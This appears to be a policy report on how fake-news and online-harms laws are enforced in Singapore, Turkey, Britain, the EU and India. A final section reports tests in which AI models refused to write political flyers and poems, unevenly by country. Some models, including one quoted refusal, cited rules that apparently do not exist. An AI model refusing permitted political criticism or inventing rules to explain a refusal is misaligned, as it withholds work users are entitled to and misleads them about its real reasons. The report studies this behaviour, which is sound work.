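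This answer is reasonable but incomplete. A site that makes many false claims should receive many corrections, whatever its politics. Carol Soon, a Singaporean policy researcher whom Goh interviewed, thinks the government targets prominent politicians and activists because people listen to them. But people also listen to ministers, and under this law only another minister could correct a minister's false statement.

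Supporters can also point to Covid-19, the subject of 44 of Goh's 163 orders. Some dealt with plain rumours, such as a story that the virus had closed a railway station. Ministers often answered these rumours within a day, and few people would call that censorship.

Enforcement of the law became harsher in 2026. CIVICUS Monitor's *Singapore* (2026) reports that the first criminal charges under it came in March, against Jay Ish'haq Rajoo, a government critic, over TikTok videos. He had already posted the correction notice that a minister ordered for a 2025 video. An activist told Teo in 2020 that people could easily comply with the law, "after which you cannot be given criminal sanctions", but Rajoo's case suggests that this may no longer be safe to assume.

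In April, prosecutors charged another activist, Kokila Annamalai, with refusing to correct posts about executions. Her trial, which began in October, was the first of its kind, according to CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026). The Online Citizen also had to pay S$10,400 for a quarter-page notice in The Straits Times correcting an article about the attorney-general's reappointment. The ministry said the notice would reach people offline. For a small publisher, the expense also works as a fine that no court imposed. Amnesty International (2026) says that the law has no public interest defence and that some orders have cut independent outlets off from online donations.

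### Critics in six other Asian countries

Researchers at the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA) have made the widest count of such cases in the region, finding at least 239 uses of these laws between 2018 and 2024 in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. They drew on archives, news reports and interviews, and describe the cases in Development and Cooperation's *Fighting the weaponisation of anti-fake news laws*. The targets were mostly journalists, academics and activists, usually over posts on Facebook, followed by YouTube and X.

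Only Malaysia had a law written specifically against fake news, which it passed in 2018 and soon repealed after a change of government. GIGA's *Repression by Legal Means* (2024), an earlier report from the same project, explains that the other governments relied on older or broader laws. These include the Philippines' cyber libel law and Thailand's law against insulting the monarch, which has little to do with falsity. The total is therefore better read as a count of how often governments used accusations of fake news than as a count of cases under falsehood laws.

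Many of the cases harmed defendants without a conviction. A Thai environmental activist had to attend court once a month for five years. Walden Bello, an academic and activist in the Philippines, expected to spend about $40,000 if his cyber libel case reached the Supreme Court. In Bangladesh, the writer Mushtaq Ahmed criticised the government's response to the pandemic and died in prison after being denied bail six times.

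The researchers also conclude that enforcement is highly partisan, with government supporters often protected. That may well be true, but the 239 cases can't establish it. The project studies how government actors use these laws against critics in civil society, so its database would not normally include a case against a government supporter or a swindler selling fake cures. The cases show that abuse of these laws against critics is common in the region, but not what share of all enforcement is abusive.

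### Turkey's investigations and acquittals

Turkey has published enough data to trace cases from investigation to verdict. Parliament added Article 217/A to the criminal code in October 2022. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, had urged parliament not to, calling the draft vague and the penalty disproportionate. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court upheld the article by seven votes to five. The majority held that a prosecutor must prove every element of the offence, including that the speaker's only intention was to cause anxiety, fear or panic, according to *Censorship Law Cases* (2026) by the Media and Law Studies Association (MLSA), which defends journalists in court. The court's president dissented, fearing a state "monopoly on truth".

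On the majority's reading, the offence is quite narrow. A journalist who reports a shortage of tents because people need tents should be safe. In practice, prosecutors used the article thousands of times. PEN Norway's *Criminal sanctions for every comment! Another barrier for journalism* (2025) gives justice ministry figures for the period up to 10 October 2024:

| Stage | 2022 | 2023 | 2024, to 10 October | Total |
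|---|---|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 216 | 2,515 | 1,859 | 4,590 |
| Investigations opened | 139 | 2,381 | 1,668 | 4,188 |
| Went to trial | not given | 223 | 161 | 384 |
| Acquittals | not given | 72 | 77 | 149 |
| Deferred verdicts | not given | 15 | 16 | 31 |
| Other convictions | not given | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| People jailed before trial | 3 | 24 | 6 | 33 |

About one investigation in eleven led to a trial, and 78 percent of the 192 verdicts were acquittals. MLSA counts 146 acquittals in the same data, which barely changes the result. A deferred verdict is a finding of guilt that stays off the defendant's record if they commit no new offence for five years, which gives them a good reason to avoid speaking out during that time.

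The acquittals alone don't show that the system works. Judges rejected most of the cases, but they also jailed 33 people before trial, nearly three times the number of ordinary convictions. Everyone else under investigation faced the possibility of prison.

An acquittal may be of little value to a defendant who has already been held in custody, as a case from November 2026 shows. İsmail Arı, a newspaper reporter, had reposted a message in which the then head of the broadcasting regulator described attending an event with a man linked to an investigation. The official complained, and the indictment accused Arı of failing to check the reliability of his source, even though the source was the official himself. *Court rules for acquittal and release of İsmail Arı* (Taşkıran, 2026) reports that Arı spent 30 days in custody before a court acquitted him.

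That month, a court sentenced the reporter Fırat Fıstık to one year and three months for a story headlined "Ministry is buying goods from Israel", according to Bianet's *'Dezenformasyon' suçlamasıyla bir ceza da Fırat Fıstık’a* (2026). Bianet's *Journalists Şaban Sevinç, Mustafa Balcı released after 49 days in prison* (2026) reports that Sevinç received the same sentence on disinformation charges the same month, after 49 days in prison. His co-defendant Balcı, who had been jailed for as long, was cleared of all charges. MLSA had written earlier in the year that every finished case against a journalist had ended in acquittal, but its own case table already listed a reporter given a deferred ten-month sentence for her earthquake coverage.

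The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Inside Turkey's Lawfare* (2026) concludes that the authorities have used the law against independent reporting. There is good evidence for this, but journalists make up a small share of the suspects. Bianet counted 83 journalists accused under the law in three and a half years. Of the 4,590 people investigated in the first two years, MLSA knew of 56 who were journalists, writers or website managers, about 1 percent. Many of the rest were presumably ordinary social media users, and almost nothing is known about what they wrote.

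### Britain, France, India and Australia

Britain's offence, part of the Online Safety Act 2023, came into force in January 2024. That summer, after an attacker killed three girls in Southport, a false name for him and a false claim that he was an asylum seeker spread online and helped set off riots. Police arrested a woman who had posted the name but later dropped the case for lack of evidence. A man in Derby got three months in prison for pretending in a live video that rioters were chasing him.

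The prosecution has to prove that the sender knew the message was false. This protects people who honestly believed the rumour, but it also means the offence can do little about a rumour most people believe, however dangerous. According to figures from early 2025, nearly 300 people had been charged under the Act's new communications offences, with 67 convictions. These figures also cover threats and unwanted sexual images, so they don't show how many convictions were for false messages.

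France's law against false statements has judges rule on them and applies only in the three months before a national vote. The Constitutional Council accepted the law in 2018 on the condition that it cover only statements that are obviously false and obviously put the vote at risk. The Council excluded opinions, parody and mere exaggeration. The best-known case concerned a May 2019 tweet in which the interior minister said May Day protesters had attacked a Paris hospital. They had actually entered its grounds, apparently to escape tear gas. Two Communist politicians asked the court to have the tweet removed. The judge refused because the minister had exaggerated a real event and nobody had spread the tweet by artificial or automated means.

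The French law may be too narrow to be very useful, since a determined liar can spread falsehoods without bots. But in one case the French opposition used it against a minister, which Singapore's opposition cannot do under Singapore's law.

Under rules from 2023, an Indian government unit would label content about the central government's own business as false, and a platform that kept labeled content up risked losing its legal immunity for it. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the Editors Guild of India challenged the rules. The Supreme Court halted the unit in March 2024, the day after the government formally set it up. Two Bombay High Court judges had disagreed about the rules, and that September a third judge decided against the rules, partly because terms such as "misleading" were too vague. The unit never issued a binding label.

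Australia's government withdrew its misinformation bill in November 2024 because it lacked the support to pass it in the Senate. The bill was more careful than most in that it set a threshold of serious harm, exempted satire and professional news, and put duties on platforms instead of users. Opponents still objected that platforms afraid of fines would remove lawful opinions, an objection that applies to online-harms laws in general.

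### What a count of cases can show

Opposition politicians account for 35 percent of the corrections in Xu's Singapore database. That share could make enforcement look more or less biased than it is, depending on how many of the false claims they made. Suppose ministers see 1,000 false claims of similar reach and seriousness and correct 20, including 7 by opposition politicians, which gives the same 35 percent share. If opposition politicians made 100 of the 1,000 claims, ministers corrected 7 percent of theirs and about 1.4 percent of everyone else's, which would be strong evidence of bias. If they made 350, ministers corrected 2 percent of the claims in both groups, and there is no sign of bias.

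None of the studies here counts the comparable falsehoods that officials left alone. Researchers could estimate this number by having independent fact-checkers collect false claims without knowing who made them, then checking which ones led to an order. Even this method would have trouble with anonymous rumours. During the pandemic, messages in Singapore blamed the hygiene of particular ethnic groups for spreading the virus. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told Goh that little could seemingly be done about them, because there was nobody to send a direction to. A law that acts on named speakers will reach politicians more easily than people who spread rumours anonymously, even if the minister applies it fairly.

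Published cases are also a selected sample. More than 72 percent of the Turkish cases that MLSA followed were against journalists and media workers, compared with about 1 percent in the ministry's figures. MLSA exists to defend journalists and goes to their trials, so its figure greatly overstates how often the law is used against them relative to other people.

Singapore's register is much better because the government announces each direction, but it still leaves out informal pressure. In October 2021 the home affairs ministry wrote to eight people and a Facebook page that it said had misrepresented the minister. Eight of the nine apologised or corrected their posts, so the official count for the episode includes only the direction issued to the ninth, the activist Jolovan Wham.

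Self-censorship doesn't appear in case records. In 2020, Teo interviewed 17 Singaporean journalists, academics and activists about Singapore's online falsehoods law, POFMA. Four said they had become more wary of posting because of POFMA alone, and seven because of POFMA together with other laws. Six thought it had not affected what they wrote. The interviewees worried less about punishment than about losing credibility, because a correction notice puts a critic in the same category as people who spread hoaxes. The sample is small and Teo chose it deliberately, so the proportions can't be generalized to Singapore as a whole.

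A low number of cases is hard to interpret, because a law that frightened everybody into silence would also produce no cases. Ministers had promised to leave academics alone and, according to Goh, they largely have. But Alton Chua, a communication researcher in Singapore, said it was hard to tell whether the government had spared academics or academics had started censoring themselves.

A count can still show that an abuse happens, how often it happens at a minimum, and whether it clusters around elections or disasters. If the count includes outcomes, as Turkey's does, it can also show that officials keep opening cases they cannot win.

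### Wording, decision-maker or courts

Vague wording, the usual first criticism of these laws, matters but does little to explain the differences in how they have been enforced. The British offence requires a specific intention, and so does the Turkish one, as Turkey's Constitutional Court reads it. Singapore's highest court set out a detailed test for its law in 2021. India's rules were among the vaguest of the six, but they harmed nobody because judges stopped them. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation found unclear definitions in democracies and autocracies alike, although control of the press was a bigger problem in the autocracies. Good wording seems to help mainly by giving willing judges a reason to refuse to apply the law, as in the case of the French minister's tweet.

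Judicial independence explains more. It is probably the main reason that India's unit never worked and that Indonesia's Constitutional Court struck down several provisions on false information in 2024. But India also appears in the GIGA count, because an independent Supreme Court does not stop local police from arresting a journalist over a post. In Turkey, investigations continued even though judges acquitted most defendants.

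Enforcement has varied most closely with who makes the first decision, especially where that person can act against a speaker before a court has ruled. A Singaporean minister can order a correction to criticism of her own ministry, and the recipient must comply while appealing. A Turkish prosecutor can open a case on an official's complaint, and the reporter may be jailed while awaiting trial. In France, a judge must hear both sides before any action is taken against a post. The British offence falls in between, since police can arrest a suspect before a court rules, but ministers have no formal part in the decision.

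Six measures can't prove this, and two of them have no enforcement record. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because countries with independent courts are more likely to give courts the first decision. The Indian case at least suggests that an independent court can make up for a badly chosen decision-maker if it acts before the decisions begin.

Like the Singaporean minister, a ministry that tests chatbots for false claims decides what is false before any court does. A correction notice leaves the criticism on the page, where readers can compare it with the government's answer. But if a developer trains a model to avoid the claim, the user sees neither the claim nor the order and has nothing to appeal.

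## Online-harms laws and how they have been enforced

An online-harms law makes online services responsible for reducing listed kinds of content or risk. A falsehood law acts on the person who made a statement, but under an online-harms law the government may never learn who that person is. The government requires the platform to assess and reduce the risks on its service, and can fine it for doing too little. The platform then chooses which posts to remove. A user whose post disappears will often see only a notice about the platform's own rules, and can't tell whether the law influenced the removal.

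Regulators in Britain and the European Union announce their fines, but nobody publishes a list of the lawful posts that platforms removed for fear of a fine. A regulator could therefore cause platforms to remove many political posts without ever fining anyone over one.

### Why fines encourage removal

Suppose a moderator is looking at an angry post about asylum seekers that might amount to the crime of stirring up racial hatred.

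1. The moderator can't be sure whether the post is illegal. A court would consider the author's intent and the context, but the moderator has perhaps a minute.
2. If the service leaves up an illegal post, the post becomes evidence that its systems don't work, which can lead to a fine.
3. If the service removes a legal post, it loses a little advertising and perhaps annoys a user. A fine is very unlikely.
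4. Removal is therefore the cheaper mistake, even when the post is probably legal.

If leaving up an illegal post costs a service £10 on average in fines and legal work, and removing a legal one costs it 10 pence, the service saves money by removing any post with more than about a 1 percent chance of being illegal. Faced with 1,000 posts that each have a 2 percent chance, it would save money by removing them all, including about 980 legal ones.

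The real incentive to remove too much is weaker than this. British and European regulators penalise failures in a service's systems, so one mistake carries almost no penalty, and a platform that removes too much loses users. But a service doesn't know how many mistakes the regulator will accept. Guidance from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also lets services enforce their own rules, which can be simpler and broader than the criminal law. Moderators then don't have to decide whether a post is illegal, but the broader rules cover some lawful speech by design. According to Arab News' *Pro-Palestine online content in UK risks censorship, rights groups warn*, Ofcom has advised large platforms that stricter moderation can spare them worries about compliance.

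The three laws below differ in how much they leave to the platform.

| | UK Online Safety Act | EU Digital Services Act | India's Information Technology Act and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Illegal content, and lawful content that could harm children | Illegal content and "systemic risks" to elections, rights, health and children | Whatever officials lawfully order a service to remove; unlabelled synthetic media |
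| Who decides on a post | The service | The service | Often an official |
| Heaviest penalty | £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | 6 percent of worldwide turnover | Loss of legal immunity; prison for defying a blocking order |
| Protection for lawful speech | A duty to consider free expression | Reasons, appeals and outside dispute bodies | Official committees that review blocking orders |

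### "Legal but harmful" in Britain

As introduced in March 2022, the bill that became the Online Safety Act 2023 would have required the largest platforms to say how they would treat content that was legal but harmful to adults. Ministers would have listed the kinds of content later. Platforms could have said they would leave such content up, but critics expected them to remove whatever ministers listed. The government dropped the duty in November 2022. It kept weaker duties that require the largest platforms to apply their own terms consistently and give adults tools to filter some content.

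The Act's duties towards children still cover some lawful content. Services must keep children away from pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also limit children's access to other material, such as bullying, hateful abuse and serious violence. A platform that doesn't know a user's age must check it or treat the user as a child, so since July 2025 many British adults have had to prove their age to see lawful posts.

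In October 2026, Ofcom recommended adding "body stigma" and depression content to the list, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's running record of the Act. Neither category is political, and some posts about depression are dangerous to children. But a platform with a crude filter could also hide conversations in which people help each other.

### What Ofcom has fined services for

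Ofcom has mostly fined pornography sites. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines against 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, for a combined £135,000. Most of the services Ofcom has pursued are small and based overseas, where debts are hard to collect.

The fines on seven of these providers, leaving out daily penalties, can be divided by the duty they broke:

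| Provider | Age checks | Illegal content | Paperwork and other breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVS | £1,000,000 | | £50,000 |
| 8579 LLC | £1,350,000 | | £50,000 |
| 4chan | £450,000 | | £90,000 |
| Suicide forum | | £950,000 | |
| Fapello | £600,000 | | £30,000 |
| Xgroovy | £700,000 | | £30,000 |
| First Time Videos | £80,000 | | |
| Total | £4,180,000 | £950,000 | £250,000 |

These fines add up to £5.38 million, about three-quarters of Ofcom's total. Age checks account for 78 percent of the £5.38 million, the suicide forum for 18 percent, and paperwork and other breaches for just under 5 percent. Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* covers AVS, and Reed Smith covers Xgroovy and First Time Videos. Two entries in the Digital Policy Alert database cover the other pornography companies: *Office of Communications fined 8579 LLC GBP 1.4 million* (2026) and *Office of Communications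 fined Fapello's provider GBP 630,000* (2026).

4chan, an American message board where extremists have long gathered, is the most political of these sites, but its main fine, £450,000, was for missing age checks, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026). Ofcom fined it another £50,000 for not assessing the risk of illegal material, and £20,000 for not explaining in its terms of service how it protects users from that material. Ofcom had already fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering an information request, and none of these fines was for an opinion.

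The clearest example of a penalty for content is the fine on the suicide forum, which had been linked to more than 130 deaths in Britain. Antoniou (2026) notes in *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement* that this fine extended the Act's enforcement to illegal content that may encourage or assist suicide. The fine seems unlikely to be a pretext for political control.

Ofcom has come closest to political speech in its dealings with X, Elon Musk's social network. In May 2026, X agreed to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist posts within 24 hours on average, and to assess at least 85 percent within 48 hours, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*. It also agreed to restrict groups banned in Britain. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X met its speed targets in the first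 quarter, but Ofcom was still concerned about hate and terrorist content.

Speed targets can reward excessive removal, because a moderator can meet a deadline by removing every doubtful post and the target doesn't measure how many of those posts were lawful. Rights groups raised a similar concern after the UK government banned the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation in July 2025. They warned that platforms might remove lawful posts about Gaza because they looked like support for terrorism.

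### Lawful posts and closed forums

The best collection of lawful speech restricted under the Act is Big Brother Watch's *Britain’s Free Speech Problem* (2026). Big Brother Watch is a civil liberties group that campaigned against the bill, so it went looking for bad examples, but some of the restrictions it found are hard to defend. X put an age check on a video in which a Conservative MP discussed how to raise the birth rate. It also put one on a video of a man searching for his relatives' bodies after an Israeli strike in Gaza, although the video showed no bodies or violence. In May 2026, TikTok cited the Act when it took down a video of Reform UK's home affairs spokesman explaining the party's migration policy, but it restored the video after a public backlash.

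Big Brother Watch examined a year of posts in eight large Reddit forums and found age checks on a BBC story about an air strike that killed three paramedics in Lebanon, and on a picture of two Green politicians on a bench. Reddit puts any post labelled "not safe for work" behind an age check. Users often apply this label themselves, and it can mean little more than that a post contains swearing. Some of these posts are therefore behind an age check because Reddit found it easier to reuse an existing label than to build a separate one for the Act's categories, and no official objected to them.

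An age check is less severe than removing a post, since adults who prove their age can still read it. But about one in ten British adults has no standard photo ID, and others won't give a website an image of their face or passport to read about a war.

Compliance paperwork has probably silenced some people more completely than any content rule. Ofcom's three risk assessment templates total nearly 100 pages when blank. The engineer Dee Kitchen closed Microcosm, which hosted about 300 small forums, the day before the first duties took effect in March 2025, because she feared personal liability and costs in the tens of thousands of pounds. Two or three of the forums survived in roughly their old form. A chatroom for the Oxfordshire town of Charlbury stayed open for a while by limiting discussion to the town itself, but has since closed. That limit would have excluded a campaigner against a national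 policy, even though nobody in government objected to the campaign.

Nadine Dorries was the minister who introduced the bill with the "legal but harmful" duty in it and took it through the House of Commons. She writes in the foreword that companies' safest choice is often to "censor first and ask questions later". Her admission is useful evidence about the incentive to censor, though she blames other MPs for adding their own projects to the bill.

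The Act contains protections for speech, including a duty on the largest platforms to protect content of democratic importance. But in February 2026, 56 members of the House of Lords complained that crucial protections were still not in force, according to the Free Speech Union's *Peers warn Technology Secretary* (2026). Platforms thus faced fines for missing age checks before some of the duties meant to restrain them took effect.

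The benefit to children is also unclear. An October 2026 Ofcom report, as summarised by Reed Smith, found no significant fall in children's exposure to harmful content in the nine months after the children's duties began. The duties may need more time. But under the three-part test, a government has to show that a restriction is necessary, which is harder if the restriction doesn't work.

### Europe and "civic discourse"

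The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess every year whether their services create systemic risks, and reduce any they find. One listed risk is any negative effect on "civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security".

The DSA does not define civic discourse, and the phrase is broad enough to raise concerns similar to those about the falsehood laws. A network of fake accounts that floods a debate would harm civic discourse. An official who disliked a popular lie, or a rude but sincere campaign against the government, might claim that it did too. But removing lawful criticism would also harm civic discourse, and the DSA lists damage to free expression as a systemic risk as well. Users can demand reasons for a removal and take the dispute to an outside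 body. A platform that ignored these duties could in principle be fined, which makes the incentive to remove too much somewhat weaker than in Britain.

The European Commission imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million, on X in December 2025. X had sold blue ticks that misled users about who was verified, kept a poor archive of its advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted data. All three breaches concerned honesty and transparency, and none involved leaving up a post. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

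The Commission's later cases under the Digital Services Act (DSA) have mostly been about fraud, children and design. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter moderation, highlights child safety and addictive design. In November the Commission told TikTok to change its feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). In December it preliminarily found Meta in breach of the DSA over millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Some used AI-generated images of public figures who had supposedly made money from an investment. Meta can still contest the finding.

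In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote, the Commission opened a case on whether TikTok had done enough about manipulation of its recommendations. Its stated concern was coordinated fake activity and political advertising rather than anyone's opinions. But the candidate who had gained from the TikTok videos opposed the political establishment, and his supporters saw the case as part of an effort to stop him.

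### India's orders and deadlines

India's government can order online content blocked itself, rather than rely on platforms' caution. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act allows this on grounds such as national security, public order and friendly relations with foreign states. Protecting friendly relations is not a permitted aim under Article 19 of the Covenant, which India has joined. The government told parliament that it had blocked nearly 37,000 web addresses between 2018 and October 2023. It keeps the orders confidential, so outsiders cannot work out what share were political.

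During the farmers' protests of February 2021, the Indian government ordered Twitter to block about 250 accounts, including that of *The Caravan*, a magazine critical of the government. Twitter blocked the accounts but restored them within hours, and the government then threatened it with prosecution. In February 2025, the website of the Tamil magazine *Vikatan* became inaccessible across India after it published a cartoon of Prime Minister Narendra Modi in shackles beside Donald Trump. The Madras High Court had the site restored the next month, on the condition that the magazine take the cartoon down while the case continued.

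Officials can also seek a post's removal more quickly by sending the platform a notice. A platform that ignores the notice can lose its legal immunity for the post. Since 2024, officials have sent many of these notices through a government portal called Sahyog. X argued in court that the portal let officials avoid the safeguards in Section 69A, but the Karnataka High Court rejected its challenge in September 2025.

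In February 2026, India's government cut the time for obeying takedown orders from 36 hours to three. The same rules require labels on realistic AI-generated or altered images, sound and video, which can help viewers recognise a fake without removing it. Few people would object to a fast deadline for a stolen intimate image, but three hours is much harder to justify for a caricature, because hardly any company can get legal advice and contact the artist in that time. India's penalties also differ from Europe's. The threat to a platform in India is that it could be sued or prosecuted over what its users wrote, so the absence of large fines does not show how much it removes.

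### How well the charge of censorship fits

American officials have made the charge most forcefully. In July 2025, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report arguing that the DSA forces American companies to censor speech worldwide, because many of them use one set of rules everywhere. Their best-known evidence was a Commission workshop exercise that treated the phrase "we need to take back our country", posted alongside an anti-Muslim meme, as illegal hate speech. In December 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA.

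The Commission answers that the DSA does not require platforms to remove lawful content, and that the fine on X had nothing to do with censorship. Defenders of the British law say much the same. After X accused lawmakers of choosing to "increase censorship", PoliticsHome's *Claims Online Safety Act curbs free speech ring hollow* replied that the Act focuses on illegal content and protecting children.

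These replies are mostly correct about the fines. Regulators in both places have penalised missing age checks, poor transparency and one extremely dangerous forum, and none of the fines described here was for political views. But the replies don't address the incentive these laws create. A law that never requires platforms to remove lawful speech can still make removal their cheapest choice, and the Reform UK video shows a platform making that choice about a party's policy.

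Informal pressure, which would not appear in a list of fines, is another weakness in the regulators' case. In August 2024, just before Musk interviewed Trump on X, Breton wrote to remind Musk of his duties on harmful content under the DSA. The Commission said that Breton had not cleared the letter with his colleagues, and no penalty followed. Still, a commissioner whose institution could fine X had warned its owner about a candidate's interview. Big Brother Watch describes a less public example in Britain, where a government unit flags posts to platforms and has monitored reactions to true events that embarrassed ministers.

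"Censorship" describes some of India's orders well, because officials picked out criticism and satire and had them blocked. It describes the British and European laws less well. Those laws have caused some lawful political speech to disappear or become harder to reach, but the cases known so far seem to result more from platforms' caution and cheap filters than from an attempt to protect a government. Nobody has measured how common such cases are. Researchers could get a better idea by asking independent lawyers how many posts in a random sample of removed posts were legal, but they would need the platforms' data.

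Independence also matters for proposed changes to these laws. Ofcom currently has to ask a court before it can have a site blocked, and Ofcom (2026) says it is unlikely to do this routinely because of the effect on free expression. In his letter, Griffiths suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent interim action itself, with limits and safeguards. That would help when a site is actively spreading abuse images, but it would also move the first decision from a judge to a regulator, an arrangement that has worked badly under several falsehood laws.

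### Chatbots and AI-generated images

Lawmakers wrote these laws mainly for platforms where people share posts, so they cover chatbots unevenly. Ofcom explains that the British Act does not apply to a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. An AI-generated image comes under the Act once a user shares it with others, or if it is pornographic.

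In January 2026, Ofcom began investigating X over sexual deepfakes of real people, including children, that users had made with Grok and shared on X. It could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, even though the model was the same. By October, Ofcom had found that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said outright that the subjects had not consented. It had narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints by then, but had not reached a decision.

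Parliament has since begun to close the gap with the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* explains that the Act allows ministers to extend the online safety rules to any internet service that can produce AI content. The power covers only illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI in serious listed offences. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds that the Act makes it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that generates certain prohibited content. Limiting the power to illegal content is a safeguard, but a chatbot seldom has the context to judge what is illegal.

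The DSA covers a chatbot built into a very large platform, because the platform must assess the risks of its features. The Commission opened its own investigation of X over Grok in January 2026. A standalone chatbot is harder to classify, though one that searches the web might count as a search engine. India's labelling rules apply to tools that make synthetic images, sound and video, but not to a chatbot's written answers.

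If these laws come to cover chatbots fully, developers will face the same consequences as the moderator with the angry post. A user whose chatbot refuses to write such a post would have to work out from the refusal alone whether the developer was preventing a crime, avoiding a fine or protecting a politician.

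## Whether a model's refusal reflects safety or censorship

Users can rarely tell whether a refusal reflects safety or censorship, because refusals read much the same whatever caused them. A model often adds an explanation, but that is also generated text and may not give the real cause. In the Oversight Board's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a protest flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey. In one refusal, it cited a rule against targeting world leaders and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." Yet it wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles III. Other models cited similar rules that, as far as the Board could tell, did not exist.

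A model's behaviour over many requests is better evidence than what it writes about itself, though it takes some care to interpret.

### Changing one detail at a time

The basic method is the matched-prompt comparison. A researcher writes two requests that differ in only one detail, such as the ruler's name, and sends each to the model several times, because its answers to the same prompt can vary. If the model refuses both equally often, a general reluctance about politics is enough to explain its refusals. If it refuses one much more often, the changed detail must matter.

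A refusal rate alone can hide the difference between safety and censorship. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested several models on paired prompts about international conflicts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B refused similar shares of the prompts outright, 21.1 and 22.2 percent. But GPT-OSS-120B refused only one version of a pair in 3.8 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for Qwen, so whether Qwen answered depended much more on which version users sent.

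The method shows that a detail matters, but not why. In *Poli-Bias*, part of the difference seems to come from models rejecting a hypothetical scenario as implausible, which could happen without any preference for a country. Names are an even bigger problem, because a researcher who replaces one king's name with another's also changes which country's laws and newspapers are relevant and how dangerous it is to protest against the king.

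### Flyers and poems about ten governments

The Oversight Board ran a comparison of this kind across countries in March 2026. It sent seven requests to 10 models from six companies. Two requests asked for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical poem), three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two for material that justified or depicted violence. Each request had a version for each of four targets in 10 jurisdictions: a named leader, an office, a governing institution and the government in general. The Board sent each version to each model five times, for a total of 14,000 requests. Of these, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

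Five of the jurisdictions actively punish criticism of the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The Board called these restrictive. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no laws against such criticism or hardly enforce them, and the Board called them permissive.

Models refused 14 percent of the requests for flyers and poems about permissive jurisdictions and 34 percent of those about restrictive ones. The gap is 20 percentage points, and the ratio is about 2.4 to 1. There were up to 2,000 requests in each group, so this means roughly 280 refusals against 680. The models varied enormously:

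| Model | Developer | Refused, permissive (%) | Refused, restrictive (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16 | 59 | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1 | 30 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7 | 35 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4 | 30 | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23 | 24 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

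If the Board's averages weight every model equally, the remaining two, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, must have refused roughly 45 percent of requests about permissive places and 65 percent of those about restrictive ones. Four of the models refused at rates close to the 34 percent average, but rates across all the models ranged from zero to well over half.

GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests wherever the target was, which looks like general caution. The difference between the two Gemini models is harder to explain. One refused nothing, while the other refused 30 percent of the requests about restrictive places. Google faces the same laws for both, so legal pressure alone doesn't determine what a Google model refuses.

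The refusals don't closely match the laws either. The Board chose Turkey because the country enforces its laws against insulting the authorities, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Erdogan. Both refused all five against the King of Cambodia. Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five against Xi Jinping but wrote four of five against the Saudi crown prince.

Taiwan is the biggest anomaly. It protects political speech, but models refused requests about it more often than requests about any other permissive jurisdiction, and more often than requests about at least one restrictive one. The effect was strongest in the two Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write four of five flyers against President Lai Ching-te, while Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote them all. The Board doesn't explain why. Taiwanese law can't be the reason, and Beijing would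 be unlikely to object to a flyer attacking Lai, whom it regards as a separatist. One guess is that the models have learned to treat Taiwan itself as a sensitive subject, regardless of whom the criticism would help. Alibaba's content filter made a similar mistake when it flagged a harmless request for a neutral analysis in the voice of Taiwan's president.

Models showed almost no gap overall on requests involving violence, refusing 94 percent for permissive jurisdictions and 92 percent for restrictive ones. This is partly because a rate of 94 percent has little room to rise. An ordinary safety rule against endorsing violence would also produce an even rate, since it applies equally to a king and a president. Grok 4 Fast, which refused less than most models, did show a gap, refusing 61 percent of these requests for permissive jurisdictions and 89 percent for restrictive ones.

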